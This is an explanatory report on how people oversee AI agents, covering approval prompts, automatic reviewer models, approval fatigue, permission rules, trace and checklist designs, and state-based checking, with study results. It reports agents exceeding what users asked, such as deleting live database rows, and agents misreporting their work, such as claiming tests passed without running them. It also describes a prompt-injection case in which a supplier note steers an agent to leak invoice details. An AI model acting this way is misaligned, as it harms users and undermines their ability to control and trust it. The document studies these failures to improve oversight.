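To run a command or send an email, an AI model has to request the action from the software around it, which runs the action, refuses it or asks the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Many tools also let users stop further prompts about similar actions.

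*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asked it to replace the word "hello" in one file. The approval prompt displayed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. Someone who can't read such code can't tell that only one word will change. One option was to stop asking about that editing command, which could have let the agent make quite different edits later without approval. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains.

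Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 80 of them, automatic approval contributed to the problem, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information. People rarely report prompts that worked, so these numbers don't show how often prompts fail.

### When to ask

A designer has four basic choices, which products often combine.

| Design | Who decides | In the meeting errand |
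|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | The user, each time | A prompt for each calendar, the event and the email |
| Ask about risky actions only | The software picks the actions, and the user decides on those | One prompt, before the email |
| Standing rules | The user, in advance | "Never email more than ten people" stops the message |
| Automatic screening | A second AI model | The model compares the email with the request and may block it |

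*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they could barely see or adjust. In the Claude chatbot, for example, Claude still created an email draft without asking under the "Needs approval" setting. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not insist on being asked. Codex let users switch automatic review on or off, but only for all tools at once. Michael and Roesner argue that prompts can create the appearance of control while the product reduces users' actual control. These products change quickly, so the settings may already be different.

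Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that screens an agent's actions automatically. The agent can read and search files, and edit those inside the project folder, without review. A second model reviews most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot affect its decision. When the second model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to deciding which actions to approve.

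In Anthropic's tests, this system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite its history. A reviewer could easily make the same mistake with the meeting errand, by taking the user's words "tell the team" as consent to email a list called "team".

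The coding tool Cursor has a similar feature. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that only about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how many harmful actions the reviewer lets through.

### Approval fatigue

The main reason for automatic screening is approval fatigue. People faced with many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading.

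The rate alone does not prove this, because most of the actions may be safe. Let d be the share of actions that are dangerous, s the share of safe actions that a user approves, and h the share of dangerous ones. Then

approval rate = (1 − d) × s + d × h

An approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully a user reviews actions. Suppose 1% of actions are dangerous. A careful user who approves 98% of the safe actions and none of the dangerous ones approves 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%, of all actions. A careless user who rejects 3% of prompts at random also approves 97%. Comparing this rate with the approval rate for plans doesn't show how careful users are either, because a plan contains more to disagree with and users may reject one just to ask for a change.

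Better evidence would come from showing people some actions that the researcher knows to be dangerous. If people reject these barely more often than safe ones, they are not telling the two apart. If they also reject fewer of the dangerous actions as they see more prompts, fatigue is a likely cause.

### Auto mode against manual review

Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped six that auto mode had allowed.

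Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each person saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may also have worked differently. Fatigue cannot explain all the misses, because testers missed more than four in five of these commands even early on. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have cared little about a project that wasn't theirs. People working on their own files might be more careful. The company does not say how often the testers or auto mode refused safe commands in this study, so the comparison covers only the dangerous commands each missed.

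A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live company database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic had advised them to review high-stakes changes themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more work in which serious harm was possible.

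Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October it announced that it would extend the mode to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this change, because it sells the agent and fewer interruptions make it practical to leave the agent running for hours. In the October announcement, it promoted auto mode by reporting that users of the mode on business plans complete about 25% more code changes, although the most productive users may have been the first to adopt it. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

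The study with testers is good evidence that hurried manual review is a weak safeguard. It doesn't show how auto mode compares with manual review by someone who gets three prompts a day and reads each one.

### How practitioners decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about their decisions and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing everything would defeat the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described having three hours to deliver something and not reading anything.

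Practitioners examine some requests more closely than others. About three quarters look more closely when the agent wants to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all are more willing to let an agent read than to let it change things. Many would never grant an agent certain permissions, such as access to sensitive data (62%) or full administrator rights (56%).

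These habits save effort and probably catch some mistakes. They would help less with the email to forty people, because the user expects an email at that point and it fits the task. Only the recipient list is wrong, and a person who checks whether the action seems reasonable may never look at the list.

Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a preference. Someone who has clicked "allow" 20 times may trust the agent, or may just be tired or in a hurry. A system that learns from those clicks could permanently allow something the user approved without paying attention. They add that "deny" is ambiguous. A user who stops an agent from opening a password file may object to opening that file or to any approach that needs the password, and an interface could offer both options.

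### Approving more and interrupting more

People can also supervise an agent without approving each action. In the same survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, 52% check the result at the end, and half set limits in advance.

Anthropic's usage study from February 2026, mentioned earlier for its estimate of irreversible actions, suggests that people move towards these methods with experience. Those with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

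Anthropic suggests that experienced users supervise differently, not less. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, a high rate of automatic approval is compatible with good oversight.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many turns needed an interruption, especially as the median turn lasts only about 45 seconds. A more serious problem is that some of the increase in interruptions would happen anyway. Users who get a prompt can stop a bad action by denying it, but once prompts are off, they can stop it only by interrupting. The extra interruptions may therefore replace only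 some of the lost denials.

Many interruptions had little to do with catching dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. To show that experienced users supervise just as well, Anthropic would have to measure what share of harmful actions each group stops. The study also did not follow the same people over time, so those who stay for hundreds of sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

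### Rules that mostly said "ask"

Standing rules seem to offer an alternative to approving each action, since users make each decision once, with time to think. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day with 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

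One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, an AI model had already sorted the actions. Eight ran automatically, and the user decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group set four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

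| | Prompts for every action | Automatic handling, with prompts for the rest | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Mean time on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Felt control | High | High | High |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, its rate was 20 percentage points lower than with prompts for everything and 14.5 points lower than with automatic handling, though only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules removed about seven prompts per person but did not reliably save time. Few people refused necessary actions. The agent completed 94% of them with prompts for everything and 97% with automatic handling. Completion was also high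 with rules, though "never" rules blocked 11 of that group's 385 necessary actions.

The rules did so little because 114 of the 140 were set to "ask", which only postponed the decision. Participants then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. Part of this difference is a selection effect. People who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the 67% excludes the actions they blocked this way. But those actions count towards the total share of overreach stopped, which at 40% was still the lowest of any group. Having set rules may have made people less wary of the prompts that followed, but there is no way to tell from this experiment.

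Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not require it, even if the participant was happy with it. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which seems mostly harmless. But people with rules also approved 24 of the 56 actions that were of a kind they had earlier said the agent should never do on its own. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details, or they may have approved without thinking. No real money or messages were involved, which could have made everyone more relaxed.

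Participants reported high control with all three designs, and the ratings for rules did not differ reliably from the others. Participants who wrote rules could influence what the agent did, and "ask" left every decision to them. They had no obvious way to notice that they were letting more through than people using the other designs.

A rule helps only if it decides some cases in advance. "Ask before sending anything" leaves every decision to the user, while "never send anything" would make the meeting errand impossible. A narrower rule such as "send to people on the invitation without asking, and ask about anyone else" works better. Yan suggests that the software could propose rules like this after repeated approvals. Users should have to confirm these proposals, given the warning from Salerno and colleagues about tired clicking. Before users choose "ask", the interface could also show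 them how many prompts to expect.

### Four versions of the same prompt

Users will still have to make many decisions, so the content of the approval prompt matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four approval screens. In one example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains the invoice lines.

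The first screen gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the action's consequence. It showed the quoted instruction and a sentence explaining that the attachment came from raw invoice lines and would go to the auditor, with links to the supporting steps. Participants were not told that the action broke the user's instruction and had to judge that for themselves.

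Eighty volunteers took part, 20 for each screen. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, for a total of 960.

| Screen | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 54 of 120 | 10 of 120 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 68 of 120 | 12 of 120 | 23 seconds |
| Details, instruction and full log | 81 of 120 | 15 of 120 | 39 seconds |
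| Same facts, organised by consequence | 91 of 120 | 17 of 120 | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence screen's added benefit over the log is less certain. After adjustment, participants approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests with the consequence screen than with the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. With the consequence screen, they decided about five seconds faster than with the log and correctly answered 82% of questions about what was happening, compared with 77% for the log and 57% for the short description, though the difference in correct answers between the consequence screen and the log could be chance. Hossain and colleagues did not measure felt control, so the experiment cannot show whether people who caught more harmful requests also felt more in control.

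The consequence screen did not help when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 of these harmful requests whether they saw the log or the consequence screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file passed through several versions. People also depend on the software to get the sentence right. In a separate test, the monitoring system behind the screen detected 107 of 120 violations. The researchers did not test whether people would notice a confident but wrong summary.

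Half the requests in the experiment were harmful, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary work, so wrongful refusals would make up a larger share of the mistakes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and people behave as they did in the experiment. With the short description, they would approve five or six harmful requests and refuse about 83 legitimate ones. With the consequence screen, they would approve two or three harmful requests and refuse about 140 legitimate ones. They would catch about three more harmful requests with the consequence screen, but they would also refuse almost 60 more legitimate ones and take twice as long over each decision.

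That may be worthwhile for payments or confidential files, but not for every small edit. The detailed screen therefore makes most sense after some other method has removed the routine actions. Automatic screening or a few specific rules can do much of this. It would be better still if the reviewing model didn't always decide alone, but passed uncertain cases to the user and spelled out the missing information, as Hossain and colleagues suggest.

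For the meeting errand, the prompt could read "You asked me to tell the team. This will email 40 people, and 35 of them are not invited to the meeting." It doesn't need to include the command or the whole trace. Its buttons could let the user send the email to everyone, send it only to the five attendees, or cancel. If the user could only allow or deny the email, they would have to re-prompt the agent to fix the list.

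## Checking the finished work

An agent may report, "I've moved the planning meeting to Tuesday and told the team," when no approval prompt appeared or the user clicked through one. If the agent made a mistake, the user can still move the event, re-prompt the agent or write to the people who got the wrong message. But first they have to notice the mistake, and the agent's report gives no sign of it.

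### Finding the error first

The share of errors that users repair after the agent has finished is

P(repaired) = P(found) × P(repaired | found)

Even a perfect repair tool fixes only the errors that users find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured both finding and fixing. They had 36 people use a coding agent to write six short Python functions each. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors. The table shows how far they got.

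| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two errors without going through all these stages. Participants fixed 26 of the 30 errors they recognised this way. Most of the unfixed errors were missed earlier, when people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. Useful checking starts with an idea of what might be wrong. In one task, for example, the code was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would have passed, but a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero.

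People had little sense of when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the error remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. After seeing the results of their first three tasks, they fixed 51% of the hidden errors, up from 28%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but chose them better. Some of this improvement may have come from practice.

Outside an experiment, checking often starts with the agent's own final message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these messages with the logs of more than 5,000 coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims. On average, a message referred to about one action in eleven. Any readable summary has to omit most of the log, so unsupported claims are a more serious problem than omissions. In one session, the agent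 reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them.

### Small errors in a long trace

A trace should let users check such claims. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, reports three studies of how well traces do this. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, described earlier, which lets users edit its plan or take over the browser. Its trace lists each action with a reason, summarises groups of actions and includes screenshots.

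Participants began by running three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a pizza in an online cart, collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Among the completed attempts, the person and the agent together got the wrong result for 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

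Most of the aquarium errors occurred because the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which happened in six attempts. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Only two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else, so a stricter standard would have produced more failures.

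Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, and some opened the trace only if the answer seemed odd. But a saving based on a guessed youth price looks no odder than one based on the real price. Participants did not always check even when they suspected a problem. One saw that the agent was not using the official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Reading the trace did not always reveal errors either. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three added items and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

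### A flowchart, citations and a checklist

The researchers then tried three shorter presentations. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The checklist listed the requirements for the answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants, who always had access to the full trace, looked at finished tasks and decided whether each answer was correct. They could also reply that there was not enough information, which the researchers accepted as a correct verdict for some tasks.

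| Design | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The checklist did best, but this is weak evidence that it was the best design. Each design came with its own three tasks, so the wrong answers shown with the checklist may have been easier to catch. People also spent over two minutes longer on each task with the checklist, and might have caught more wrong answers with the flowchart if they had taken as long.

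On average, participants liked the checklist best, slightly more than the citations. But when eight of them ranked the designs by how well they supported checking, the full Magentic-UI trace came first because of its detail. They still wanted the trace available, although they found it tiring to read.

### Thirteen errors caught with either interface

For the last study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the highlighted passage and screenshot behind it. The baseline had the same trace and screenshots without the checklist, highlights or links. With each interface, twelve new participants judged four answers, two right and two wrong, and had about five minutes per answer.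 The agent ran on GPT-5.

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 to 37 correct verdicts out of 48. The paper does not state how many wrong answers people caught, but its figures are detailed enough to work this out. Let c be the number of wrong answers caught with the baseline and r the number of right answers rejected. There were 24 answers of each kind, so

c + (24 − r) = 35, which gives c = 11 + r

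The paper also gives the mean time for each kind of verdict and for all verdicts together. Only r = 2 and c = 13 reproduce the overall mean of 232.9 seconds:

(13 × 270.8 + 11 × 251.9 + 2 × 151.3 + 22 × 208.4) / 48 = 232.9

The four terms refer to wrong answers caught, wrong answers accepted, right answers rejected and right answers accepted. For the new interface, the paper lists no rejected right answers, so people accepted all 24 right answers. That leaves 37 − 24 = 13 wrong answers caught. The mean confidence ratings are consistent with these counts.

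| | Baseline | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Mean time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The small gain in accuracy therefore came entirely from two right answers that people no longer rejected. Avoiding a false alarm saves time, but people still missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new interface may have helped them catch the others faster, though with so few cases the time difference could be due to chance.

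The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the baseline, people who accepted a wrong answer were 1.4 points less confident than people who accepted a right one, so double-checking whenever they felt unsure would have caught some mistakes. With the new interface, people were about equally confident in both cases, so doubt no longer helped them find mistakes. Confidence in accepted wrong answers rose from 3.64 to 4.82, but this is based on only 11 verdicts per interface. The effect size was 0.85, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

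The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers made the checklists and highlights by hand from the agent's own account, so the checklist showed a tick even when the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. A real product would have to generate the checklists and highlights automatically, which could add mistakes, though an independent check could catch some of the agent's. The study tested neither. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have made the two interfaces look more alike than they would in ordinary use. People without experience of agents might do worse than these employees.

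Two similar experiments had similar results. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gave 14 people live copies of the web pages an agent had relied on, with its search terms and filters still in place. Compared with ordinary source links, the copies cut the time to reach a correct answer from 168 to 130 seconds and raised confidence from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the correct answer in 19 of 28 cases with the copies and 17 of 28 with source links, but this difference could easily be due to chance. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people detected slightly more problems per session with a more transparent interface (2.12 compared with 1.75), but their success rate was about the same (0.53 compared with 0.50).

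The small MUSE experiment described earlier had a more hopeful result, with people given summaries and warnings succeeding more often than people given raw logs. If that was not luck, one possible reason is that the warnings came from a separate check of the agent's work, so the interface could show information that contradicted the agent's claims. The hand-made checklist, by contrast, mostly repeated those claims.

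### Why a reasonable process persuades

In the study of the three designs, people who accepted a wrong answer often gave a reason like this one: "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." They were usually right about the process. To work out the aquarium saving, an agent should find the daily prices, multiply by four visits and subtract the cost of the passes. An agent that guesses the youth price follows the same steps, so a flowchart shows the correct steps but not the guess.

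How much a reasonable-looking process should reassure someone depends on how often wrong answers have one too. In terms of odds,

odds that the answer is right, given a reasonable process = odds beforehand × P(reasonable | right) / P(reasonable | wrong)

Suppose 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones come with a process that looks reasonable. The last fraction is then about 1.06, so seeing a reasonable process hardly changes the odds that the answer is right. An unreasonable process is still informative, and some participants caught errors because the agent had skipped a step, but the absence of an obvious flaw doesn't prove that the answer is right.

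People also tended to check what was easy to check. They confirmed the arithmetic, or that a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. Passing these checks can make an answer feel well tested. The presence of evidence also made answers feel better tested, and some people did not open all the screenshots behind a claim.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when agents departed from their plans, their final messages tended to resemble the plans more than what the agents had done. A user who approved a plan may therefore read a summary that matches it even though the agent did something else. The comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading, editing and running commands, so it does not show that the messages were false.

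In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested explanations on people who could rarely check the answers themselves. Five groups of 25 people judged an AI's answers, half of them wrong, to hard science and mathematics problems.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
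| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The paper concludes that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. The figures suggest this is true of one-sided arguments, although people who saw them accepted only slightly more wrong answers. Full reasoning led people to accept more right answers and did not change how often they accepted wrong ones, so it helped them somewhat. People shown both sides accepted wrong answers least often, but the seven-point gap between them and the group given no explanation could be due to chance in groups this small.

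People judged the AI's answers less accurately when they found its explanation helpful. When they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. People can also check the reasoning less carefully when they believe the answer. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with a model's answer detected fewer of the errors in its argument.

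### Too short to show the error, too long to read

Showing users every step doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 96 web agent runs and marked the steps someone would need to trace or check the answer. The average run had 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 were needed. The rest included failed attempts, scrolling and page loads. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people trying to diagnose a model's reasoning also found it too long and repetitive, and one asked for a tool to flag possible errors.

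A summary can leave out the detail that is wrong. "Found ticket prices" could describe an agent that looked up every price or one that guessed the youth price. Leaving out the order of events also causes trouble. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the checklist, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One said the checklist's context was "very torn apart".

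Showing an agent's work at several levels of detail partly solves the problem of checking it. MUSE has a slider with five levels, from the title of each stage through summaries and lists of actions down to the code and its output. The five people who had the slider moved it 162 times, often after a warning or when a stage had just finished. They scrolled 61 times per task, compared with 147 for people who had raw logs.

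Layers help only if the top one gives users a reason to look further. "Found ticket prices" gives them no reason to open it, whereas "Youth price not found, so I estimated it" points them to the problem. What the top layer mentions probably matters more than how many layers are below it.

### What a checking screen should show

The screen should list the agent's assumptions near the top, starting with those that could change the result most. Participants praised the listed assumptions, and two used them to find errors. For the aquarium task, the screen should state that the agent used prices for non-residents. If users can edit this assumption, as in the data analysis interfaces described earlier, they can correct it there. A short list may cause distrust, since two participants suspected that an overview with few or no assumptions was leaving things out.

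The screen should also list what the agent looked for and did not find, and what it used instead. Failing to find evidence for a requirement is different from finding evidence against it, so the two need separate marks. One participant ranked the checklist first because the other designs conveyed confidence without showing what was missing. Others wanted to know which sources the agent had never consulted. People cannot easily find such gaps in a trace, because it records only what the agent did.

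Every important claim needs a link to its evidence, preferably to the page as the agent saw it. In one run that Zhang and colleagues examined, the agent named the bar closest to a museum from the model's own knowledge, without visiting a page to confirm it. With an empty list of evidence next to the answer, the user would see this at once. For a claim such as "all tests pass", Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking to the action that verified it and marking claims that no action verified.

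| On the screen | In the meeting errand |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Took "the team" to mean the "team" mailing list, which has 40 people |
| Not found | Working hours for one of the five attendees |
| Evidence | The sent message with its recipients, and the new start time in each attendee's time zone |
| Not checked | Whether the people on the list are invited to the meeting |

The last row matters because a user who knows what nobody has checked can choose a useful test. MUSE helps with this by letting a user highlight a number in the results and pick a way to check it, such as recalculating it from the data. The system then runs the check without changing the agent's work.

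A bare green tick is a poor substitute, especially if it comes from the agent that did the work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that checked their own work. On average, they detected 61% of their wrong results and passed 90% of their right ones. At those rates, an agent that gets 80 of 100 tasks right would tick 72 right results and about 8 wrong ones, so roughly 10% of the ticked results would be wrong, compared with 20% of all results. Such a tick can help a user decide which results to read first. A tick beside "told the team" should at least state what the agent checked, because an agent that confirms only that the email was sent would also tick the message to forty people.

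## Stating what must change, what must stay and what can be undone

If the user has specified the five people who should receive an email, a check can catch one addressed to forty. An interface can therefore leave the steps to the agent and ask the user what should be true when the task is done, including what must not change. A separate checker then compares the user's answers with what the applications show.

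### From steps to facts

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a research interface that works this way. In the paper's example, a user wants to postpone a project briefing by one day. The calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, but a flight booking has to stay as it is. The user could edit the agent's plan to remove a step that changes the flight, but the agent could include that step again if it later wrote a new plan.

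TaskVM lists the relevant facts beside the live applications. For each one, the user can see the value they want, whether they have protected it, and what the screen currently shows. Suppose the briefing moves from Tuesday to Wednesday and the agent has just reported that it has finished:

| Fact | What the user wants | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the calendar | Wednesday | Wednesday |
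| Date in the announcement | Wednesday | Tuesday |
| Flight booking | No change | No change |

The task counts as complete only if

valid ⇔ (observed ⊨ desired) and (observed ⊨ preserved)

where ⊨ means "satisfies". The announcement still gives the old date, so the task is incomplete whatever the agent reports. It would also be incomplete if both dates were right but the flight had changed.

The checker is a separate call to an AI model that looks at new screenshots and does not receive the agent's reasoning. It looks for evidence that the agent made the change, so something that was already true does not count as the agent's work. However, the agent and the checker both ran on GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, so they could make the same mistakes. The checker can also use only what is on the screen, and a booking page may show a new date even though the airline has not processed the change.

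The user can revise the facts while the agent works. If a colleague asks for Thursday instead, the user changes the desired date. TaskVM then discards any action the agent had proposed for Wednesday but not yet carried out, and the flight stays protected.

Like a prompt, this approach depends on the user knowing what to specify. Someone may protect the flight but forget the hotel. Displaying the facts may remind them, but only if the software picks out the ones that matter.

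### Three classes of action

TaskVM also labels actions by what a user can do about them afterwards. A reversible action, such as typing text into a draft, leaves nothing behind once the agent undoes it. A compensatable action has a lasting effect that another action can offset; for example, the agent can send a cancellation after a mistaken notice. An irreversible action, such as completing a payment, can be neither undone nor offset. Before a rollback, which returns the task to an earlier point, TaskVM shows which effects it can and cannot undo.

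Moving the briefing back in the calendar is close to reversible, although the people invited may already have seen the change. The announcement is harder to classify. Yang and colleagues use a follow-up message as their example of compensation, yet one of their experimental tasks treats a sent message as irreversible. Both labels make sense, because a correction can stop people coming on the wrong day but can't make them forget the first message. A button for this should read "Send a correction", because "Undo" would imply that the first message can be taken back.

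### Small gains and long running times

Yang and colleagues tested TaskVM on 36 automated cases in simulated applications. They compared it with an agent that acted directly on the screen and with one that planned first. All three used the same model.

| | TaskVM | Direct agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the required final state | 22 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Passed every applicable check | 21 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
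| Restored an earlier state on request | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Total running time | 19,960 seconds | 9,010 seconds | 6,695 seconds |

TaskVM passed slightly more cases but took about nine minutes per case, compared with four for the direct agent and three for the planning agent. The extra time went into compiling the facts and redrawing the interface as well as checking, and the benchmark does not time these steps separately.

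The gain is uncertain. TaskVM passed six cases that the direct agent failed, including all three that required a sequence of steps, but failed three that the direct agent passed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. No system passed any of the three cross-application cases or the three involving irreversible actions. That is discouraging for an errand like the briefing, which uses both a calendar and a messaging application.

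TaskVM differed most clearly from the other two agents in restoring an earlier state, but those agents had no rollback command. The researchers also based the cases on TaskVM's design. The result shows that an agent with a rollback command can sometimes use it successfully, although TaskVM failed in two of six attempts.

### The same agent run with two interfaces

In the main user study by Yang and colleagues, 37 people, mostly students and researchers, each did three short tasks with TaskVM and three with a chat interface. Something changed partway through each task. In one, for example, the agent sent a message saying that a weekly meeting had moved, and the experimenter then asked for this to be undone.

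Both interfaces replayed the same recorded agent run, with the same errors at the same moments. When participants did something the script did not cover, an operator steered them back to it.

| | TaskVM | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery control: felt able to influence, stop and correct the agent (out of 7) | 5.56 | 4.63 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| Correct intervention at the scripted point | 12 of 35 (34.3%) | 12 of 35 (34.3%) |
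| Correct intervention by the end of the task | 18 of 35 (51.4%) | 18 of 35 (51.4%) |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 13.2 points | 25.8 points |
| People who used rollback | 11 of 37 | 2 of 37 |

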